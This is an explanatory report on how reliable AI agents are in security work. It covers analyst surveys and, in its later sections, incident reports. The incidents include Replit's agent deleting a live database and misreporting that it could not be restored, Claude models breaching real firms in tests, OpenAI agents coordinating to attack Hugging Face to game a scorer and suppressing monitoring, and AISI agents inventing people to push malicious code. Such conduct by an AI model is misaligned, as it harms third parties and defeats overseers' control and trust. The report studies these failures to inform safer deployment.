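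Cobalt, which sells penetration testing, surveyed 455 security leaders and practitioners. Bright Defense's *Confidence in Automated Pen Testing Drops to 9%* (2026) reports that 78 percent of them had experienced critical false negatives from fully automated scanners. Only 9 percent supported relying entirely on automation, down from 29 percent in 2025. The 78 percent includes anyone who had seen even one serious miss, so it doesn't show how often the scanners miss things. Some of the scanners may not have used AI agents.

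### Can teams tell when an agent invents an answer?

In October 2026 Cisco, which owns the monitoring business Splunk, published a survey about monitoring that covered 2,050 people in ten countries. They worked in IT operations and engineering, not security, but many used agents for a task similar to security work, finding out why a system had gone wrong. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, 85 percent said it was important to see when a model invents an answer, and 58 percent said they could reliably catch it.

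Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) words the second answer differently, as the ability to "effectively monitor for potential AI hallucinations". This is a weaker claim, because a team can monitor for hallucinations and still miss most of them. Under either wording, the 58 percent figure measures how many people were confident and doesn't show what share of hallucinations they caught.

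Some of that confidence looks misplaced. In Cisco's *Splunk State of Observability 2026* (2026), 56 percent of respondents said they could not measure things such as the quality of a model's responses. If everyone answered both questions, at least 14 percent said they could catch invented answers but could not measure quality. Cisco sells software for monitoring AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in this gap too.

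Infosecurity Magazine reports that 86 percent of respondents said they detected problems faster with AI, although only 36 percent called the improvement significant. Another 14 percent said problems had become harder to detect and resolve, partly because of the time they spent double-checking the agent, which engineers call the "verification tax".

### Too much trust and too little

Merlin Gillespie, chief technology officer of the security company Cybanetix, has seen an AI's conclusion unsettle teams even when the underlying data suggested a harmless explanation. He thinks AI summaries help analysts understand an alert faster but can weaken the judgement of analysts who treat them as authoritative.

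Vendors have the same worry. The *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), Elastic's summary of research by the training organisation SANS Institute, says an analyst who trusts a bad tool is a bigger risk than the tool itself. Rapid7 (2026), which commissioned the research firm Omdia to survey 500 security professionals, lists over-reliance and the loss of analysts' skills among the real risks.

These warnings come from people who have done the work, but they do not measure how often analysts accept a wrong verdict. A direct test would give two groups of analysts the same alerts and show one group an AI's verdicts, some of them deliberately wrong. If that group missed more of the attacks the AI had called harmless than the other group did, its members trusted the AI too much.

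Even slight inattention can matter when errors are rare. Suppose an agent closes 10,000 alerts, 10 of which were real attacks. A reviewer who checks every closure carefully and notices 90 percent of the errors lets about one attack through. If she carefully checks only one closure in ten, she lets about nine through. She would be right to agree with the agent 9,990 times, so her daily experience gives her little reason to look harder.

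Penetration testers seem to have the opposite problem. In the Pentest-Tools.com survey, 51 of 156 respondents named false positives or fabricated results as their biggest frustration with AI tools. ITPro's *I bought the tool to save time* quotes one security manager who complained of "confidence that turns out to be just a big lie". Pentest-Tools.com says that testers who catch a fabrication then scrutinise genuine findings more closely.

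The difference may come from how people discover an agent's errors. A tester who tries an exploit that the agent made up sees it fail the same day. An analyst who accepts a wrong "harmless" verdict may not learn of the mistake until the intruder does damage, and perhaps not even then. A triage agent can therefore have a better reputation than it deserves.

Gillespie distrusts vendors who advertise how far they reduce the number of alerts, since the product may be suppressing real warnings. One Reddit user tested a language model on 348 alerts known to be false and one simulated attack. The model was 71 percent accurate, misclassifying about 101 of the 349 alerts, including the attack. A program that called every alert harmless would also have missed the attack but would have been 99.7 percent accurate. A single attack is too few to estimate a miss rate, but the test shows why a buyer should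 ask for that rate separately from overall accuracy.

Checking an AI's work can also make analysts better at their own. At Cybanetix, investigations improved when analysts retraced the AI's steps and tested its reasoning, a process Gillespie compares to guided learning. A company that buys an agent so it can employ fewer analysts would lose this benefit.

### The case for more autonomy

An agent that makes mistakes may still be better than nobody looking at all. In Dropzone's survey, 55 percent of alerts were never investigated, and only 2 percent of organisations said they fully investigated every one. Other surveys give different figures, and here too the sponsors sell tools that investigate alerts:

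- Ponemon's respondents, surveyed for Crogl, received an average of 4,330 alerts a day and investigated 37 percent, which leaves 63 percent.
- Vectra AI surveyed 1,450 practitioners and decision-makers, whose organisations left 63 percent of alerts unaddressed, according to TechIntelPro's *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap* (2026).
- Prophet Security's survey had 250 respondents, as Davison (2026), in *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored*, reports. They left an average of 28 percent uninvestigated, with a median of 22 percent.

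Respondents must also mean different things by "investigate". Prophet's respondents said that a thorough investigation took an average of 75 minutes. At that rate, the roughly 1,600 alerts that the average organisation in Ponemon's survey investigates each day would take 250 analysts eight hours. Few organisations have close to that many analysts, so a lot of the alerts probably get only a quick look or an automatic check.

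In Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), 60 percent of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later turned out to involve a risk to customer data, an outage or a disruption to the business. Thirty-four percent said this had happened at least three times in a year.

Even a mediocre agent could help with the alerts that security teams now ignore. The simplest agent in ALERT-BENCH missed 40 percent of attack alerts, but a team misses every attack behind the alerts it never looks at. This is not a reason to hand over alerts that analysts already investigate well. The agent's precision would probably be lower on the ignored alerts, because teams presumably ignore the ones that look least suspicious.

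The other argument is speed. Prophet's respondents take an average of 55 minutes to pick up an alert, and a thorough investigation takes another 75 minutes, so it ends two hours and ten minutes after the alert. The FBI described ARTEX intrusions that reached privileged access in under three hours. A team that spends more than two of those hours investigating has little time left to respond.

But most of that delay comes before anyone has to make a decision. An agent that can read logs but not change anything could start investigating at once and have the evidence ready for an analyst, which is how Candon says Dropzone's agents work. The case for letting an agent act alone is strongest at night and at weekends, when there may be no analyst awake to approve its actions.

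Practitioners' views of AI's benefits depend heavily on the question asked. In the Omdia survey, 97 percent reported positive outcomes, according to Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026). In the Ponemon survey, only 44 percent said AI by itself was effective in the SOC. Even so, 91 percent of practitioners in a new survey plan to give AI more autonomy in 2027, according to a sponsored article, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn’t* (2026).

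### Widening autonomy in stages

Security teams that let AI agents act usually give them autonomy gradually, according to *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, a Help Net Security article by a writer from Exaforce, which sells an AI platform for security operations centers. At first the agent investigates an alert, sets out the evidence and recommends an action, which an analyst approves or rejects. The system records every step. Once the agent has a good record on one category of alerts, the team lets it act alone on that category, within limits the team sets.

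It makes sense to decide this separately for each type of alert, because an agent's average can hide large differences between types. For example, a team that looked only at AIDA's low overall miss rate in ALERT-BENCH might have let it close alerts about intruders gaining privileges, even though it missed one of the two such alerts in the test.

A team needs many checked verdicts to show that an agent is reliable. If people check 299 representative verdicts and find no mistakes, the team can be 95 percent confident that the agent's error rate is below 1 percent (since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05). Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. Most of those verdicts will concern harmless alerts, so the team needs a separate test of how often the agent misses attacks. To show that it misses fewer than 1 percent of attacks of a given type, the agent must catch 299 of them without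 a miss. If one alert in a thousand is such an attack, that means roughly 300,000 alerts. In practice, the team would have to stage attacks or replay old ones, and repeat the tests whenever the vendor changed the model.

The action an agent takes matters as much as the alert it responds to. Blocking an unknown internet address for an hour does little harm if the agent is wrong, but wiping a server may permanently destroy data. Splunk's respondents seem to reason this way. They readily let agents adjust alert settings, which take a minute to restore, but about a quarter never let them write new code. SC Media reports that Prophet's guide for buyers, written with former Gartner analysts, also leaves critical actions to people.

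An action that can be undone may still do harm before anyone undoes it, so reversibility is not the only test. An administrator can restore a disabled account in a minute, but if the account belongs to a doctor on night duty, the doctor may be locked out for hours before anyone restores it. A closed alert is easy to reopen, but only if somebody looks at it again, so a person should re-examine a random sample of the alerts an agent closes.

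Rochford recommends that vendors add circuit breakers, which halt a chain of automatic actions when the agent's confidence drops, and let agents give verdicts other than "harmless" and "malicious". A circuit breaker works only if the agent's confidence drops when it is wrong, and Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence often did little to help identify failures. Missing evidence may be a better trigger, because ordinary software can detect it. The Exaforce writer advises buyers to ask whether a system pauses or continues when data is missing. In ALERT-BENCH, a rule that no agent may close an alert after an empty search would have stopped 211 wrong dismissals, but it would also have sent analysts more than 900 harmless alerts.

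### What governments advise

On 1 May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They advise organisations to anticipate what could go wrong and to monitor their agents continuously. According to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), they also recommend building in security controls from the start and introducing agents gradually, beginning with lower-risk tasks.

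An unofficial digest, *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), describes a stricter position, that organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Applied literally, this would rule out much of what SOCs already do, because a triage agent has to read logs and sometimes employees' email. The word "only" also leaves no room for the staged approach, which "starting with" lower-risk tasks allows.

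The agencies also suggest looking for alternatives to agents for repetitive work, including ways to reduce it. If one badly written rule sets off a thousand false alerts a day, a SOC can correct the rule instead of using an agent to close the alerts, and the corrected rule will behave the same way every time.

In the United States, NIST also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, led by CAISI, to develop technical standards and guidance on matters such as security and how agents identify themselves, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury notes that CAISI's request for information, which prompted the Princeton reply, is also meant to inform future guidance.

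The SANS Institute (2026), which surveyed 536 security and IT practitioners, gives the most specific advice on measurement. It recommends that organisations track precision and recall (the share of real cases an agent catches) instead of judging success by how much AI they have deployed. A SOC that followed this advice would know how often its own agent is right, which none of the vendors' surveys show.

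## Incident reports on agents with access to real systems

Incident reports can show how much harm an agent did, but they rarely show how often the same agent ran without causing harm. Most of the incidents below happened while developers or evaluators were testing agents, often with safeguards switched off. In each one, the agent had more access than its job required.

### Replit's agent and the deleted database

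In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building software with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code from instructions in ordinary language. The agent deleted his live database even though he had declared a code freeze, meaning it was not to change anything without his permission. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) presents this as Lemkin's claim, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Masad wrote that the company had seen Lemkin's public post, so Replit seems to have learned of the problem from its customer.

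The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He restored it himself, and Fortune (2025) reports that he thought the agent had either made up its answer or didn't know what recovery options it had. The false answer could have done more lasting damage than the deletion, because a customer who believed it would have given up on recoverable data.

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and had ignored an instruction to show him every change first, according to SFist (2025). This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model asked why it did something will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it describes what happened inside the model.

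Masad's account is more useful. An agent meant to develop software had been able to change a running business's data. Replit began automatically separating development from live data, improved its recovery tools, and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. These changes limit the damage an agent can do when it disobeys instructions, but don't make it more likely to follow them.

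### Six test runs that reached real companies

A year later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent must break into a machine in a fictional network and retrieve hidden data.

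The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environments. The prompt also set no limits on where to look for the data. Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring it uses to prevent misuse of its released models, but the models had received their usual safety training.

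During an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking an invented company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs, it attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the system was real, but this did not cause it to stop. In two of them, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

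Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on the Python registry PyPI. Early in the run it reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. It took this as proof that they were staged, but the year was correct. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

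The third model, which Anthropic had built for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run it noticed that the system had no connection to the exercise, concluded that it was real, and stopped.

Anthropic did not find the incidents until late July, when it searched its old test records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The earliest incident dated from April. The two victims that Anthropic could reach had not detected the intrusions.

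The six runs were among 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500, so 99.996 percent of the runs passed without a break-in. That is within the 99.9 to 99.999 percent that the Princeton group thought critical work would need, but three organisations were still breached. The break-in rate may be much higher among runs in which an agent found a working connection, but Anthropic does not give that number.

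Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because people had given the models false information. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it planned to let METR review the records independently. The conclusion fits the third model well but fits Opus 4.7 badly, because Opus kept attacking after recognising that the company was real.

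### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident also began as a test. In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given software flaw. Several models took part, but the main one was an internal research model with reduced safeguards. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone.

About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, and between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

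Many of the agents were accidentally given impossible tasks, in which the flaw could not be exploited, so they looked for another way to get a passing score. Within hours they could produce the answers, but they expected the automatic scorer to check the record of their work and reject any answer obtained improperly. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI never ran, as far as Wijk and colleagues know.

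Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Hugging Face's own investigators thought the agents were looking for solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. METR's researchers had better evidence of motive because they read the agents' messages and reasoning.

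The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and so much text to examine that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. About 7 percent of the records they evaluated also contained false entries, all small, made by the agents under investigation.

The intruders were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The company said they had accessed only five of its customers' datasets, all apparently connected with security benchmarks. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity in its own systems until 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, and disclosed on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

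### New disclosures and a lawsuit

On 16 October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company rated two of them critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

On 18 November OpenAI described an agent that had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. The agent wrote the scripts after its context, the text that a model can take into account at one time, was reset. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist prompt injection. If so, a defence against attackers introduced a new fault in the agent.

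California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of failing to secure and monitor its tests, and calls the Hugging Face attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a court to declare OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, order changes, and make the company give up profits from risky practices. OpenAI answered that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has tested the allegations.

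The complaint also describes an agent that left its test environment on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened security. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for two more hours until people intervened. Detection is not assured either. The complaint says OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

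Bonta says that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI allegedly told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and had published 27 of those cases by the time of the lawsuit. This does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases from several developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. These counts use different definitions and don't include the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

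At least one of the incidents in the complaint has been confirmed by someone outside the company. In September, Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for Medicare statistics and accessed non-public files, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports.

### Out of scope in a British test

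AISI also had an incident, and its report gives a better idea of frequency because it includes the number of runs. In July 2026, AISI gave seven models a security challenge on two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

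Mythos 5 acted outside the permitted scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), and Sol in 1 of its 35 (3 percent). The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the internet that later agents found and used.

AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers and deliberately allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. The task description named several systems as out of scope, but nobody told the agents what they were allowed to do on the open internet, according to OpenAI.

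In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. AISI's general security monitoring detected the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

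AISI names the agents' persistence and the difficulty of the task as causes. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to think it had to go out of scope to succeed. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the mistake does not fully explain the behavior. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

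### Simulating the same behaviour

After this incident, AISI built a simulation to measure how often models would attempt such an attack. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios in which an agent is stuck on a difficult security challenge and internet access seems to be on by accident. The researchers ran each scenario five times. Other language models simulated the internet, including its websites and people, so no agent could reach a real system. The researchers again switched off the classifiers, which they think would have blocked much of what the agents did.

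Without being asked to, GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, meaning it tried to get malicious code into software that others depend on. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 percent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, although GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios. Some agents ran out of time while still struggling with an early stage of the attack, so part of Astra's higher rate may reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness.

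Clearer instructions made Astra much less likely to act against outside targets. In the ten scenarios that had most often provoked this behavior in early testing, it did so in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49.

Asking for permission helped much less. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked to take a specific action in 82 percent of runs. It always received the same automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44 percent of runs it treated the message as approval, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic. An approval step gives no protection if the software around the agent automatically approves requests when nobody is there to review them.

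The main weakness of the study is that Astra may have detected that the environment was simulated. A model that detects a simulation might attack more freely than it would in a real system. Souly and colleagues believe this influenced some of Astra's behaviour, but they still find the behaviour concerning.

In OpenAI's own tests, however, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra did so 0 percent of the time, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to lose data or make unauthorised transactions in realistic office work.

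Both sets of results could be right, because they come from different situations. An agent may stay within its limits when it has a task it can complete and ignore them when it is stuck and has open internet access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Before trusting Astra, a company would have to test it in conditions like the company's own, including on tasks the agent cannot complete.

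### Three causes, and whether they are reliability failures

The reported causes fall into three groups, and most of the incidents involve more than one.

| Incident | Misread environment | Missing or weak limit | Pursuit of a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Agent wrongly said the data was lost for good | A development agent could change live data | None reported |
| Anthropic | Models took real companies for part of the exercise | Internet open by mistake, no stated scope | Yes, to find the hidden data |
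| Hugging Face | Agents expected a check that apparently did not exist | Agents could contact each other and outside systems | Main cause |
| AISI, live internet | Some agents thought there was no permitted solution | Internet open on purpose, no live monitoring of the test | Yes, to solve the challenge |

The Replit incident is the easiest to classify as a reliability failure. The agent violated a clear instruction, then gave its user false information about the result. Nothing suggests it had anything to gain. But one incident cannot show how the agent would behave across many similar cases, and a badly written script with the same access could have deleted the same database.

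One argument against calling the Anthropic incidents reliability failures is that the models acted sensibly on false information. A human tester with the same briefing might have attacked the same website. But Anthropic concedes that a human who had to go to as much trouble as Mythos 5 did to publish its package would probably have realized that the exercise had become real. Mythos considered the possibility once, dismissed it for bad reasons and never reconsidered. That looks like a failure of predictability in the Princeton sense, since the model's confidence did not follow the evidence. Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly worked out where it was but did the wrong thing in all four runs, so better consistency would not have helped.

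Of these incidents, the Hugging Face attack is the hardest to describe as unreliability. Ordinary unreliability would produce scattered errors, but about 700 agents worked on the same target, many of them after recognising that it was outside their task. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026). The name suits an agent that does what the scorer rewards, regardless of what its owner intended.

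It could still be included, because the Princeton account of reliability counts broken constraints as safety failures, whatever the motive. All of these incidents qualify under that definition, but so would an agent that committed sabotage deliberately and with perfect consistency, so calling an agent "unreliable" in this sense explains very little.

The distinction affects which remedies will work. A majority vote among several agents can remove random errors, but it does nothing when the agents have the same incentive, and it makes matters worse if they can coordinate. At most about 6 percent of OpenAI's agents joined the message board. Testing agents in isolation could have measured how often one looked for a way to cheat, but not what hundreds would do once they had found each other.

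AISI's case falls in between. The same model behaved inconsistently, staying within scope in 34 runs and leaving it in nine. If each run carried the same independent risk, a team that tried the challenge three times would have had about an even chance of seeing the model stay within scope every time. In the later simulation, one added sentence affected behavior, which also suggests poor robustness to wording. But inventing several people to deceive a maintainer is not an accidental error, and AISI thinks the deception arose because it served the task.

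Another view is that the people running the tests failed, not the agents. Willison (2026), a software developer, describes the AISI incident as the institute accidentally attacking others with the safety filters off. On this view, an organisation that gives a persistent agent a hard target and an open internet connection should expect the agent to use the connection to pursue the target. AISI accepts much of this, and says it was too slow to revisit its decision to allow internet access as models improved.

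Weak limits contributed to every incident in the table, so stronger ones would probably have prevented or reduced the harm in each, whatever was going on inside the model. But researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI found every model it tested sometimes cheated on its security evaluations, so the pursuit of a score does not appear to be confined to a few models.

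### Rarer errors, greater harm

Engineers often define risk as the probability of a failure multiplied by its severity. A more capable agent may fail less often and still be riskier if each failure does enough extra damage.

In an invented example, a company's old agent makes a harmful error in 1 task out of 100, at an average cost of $1,000. Its new agent makes one in 1 task out of 1,000, but the company has given it wider access because it performs so well, and an average error now costs $50,000. Over 10,000 tasks, the old agent makes 100 errors that cost $100,000 in total, while the new one makes 10 errors that cost $500,000, so the expected loss is five times higher even though errors are ten times rarer.

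The company may not anticipate this. The new agent has a 90 percent chance of completing 100 tasks without an error, compared with 37 percent for the old one, and an error-free record persuades people to widen an agent's access.

There is evidence that the possible severity of these incidents is rising. In December 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A typical run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. If Sol had gone out of scope and reached a network like this one, it would probably have failed to take control, but Astra might have succeeded.

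AISI had disabled the models' safeguards for the test, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration error gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

The evidence on probability is mixed. The rate of out-of-scope attacks rose more than fourfold from Sol to Astra in AISI's simulation but fell from 48 percent to zero in OpenAI's test. Greater capability can also reduce the harm from an error if the agent recognises its mistake sooner. Only the newest of the three models in Anthropic's report stopped when it realised its target was real, although Anthropic rightly says that three incidents are too few to establish a trend.

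The severity of an error also depends on the owner's decisions. In the invented example, suppose the company narrows the new agent's access so that an average error costs $5,000. The agent still fails as often, but its expected loss over 10,000 tasks falls to $50,000, half that of the old agent.
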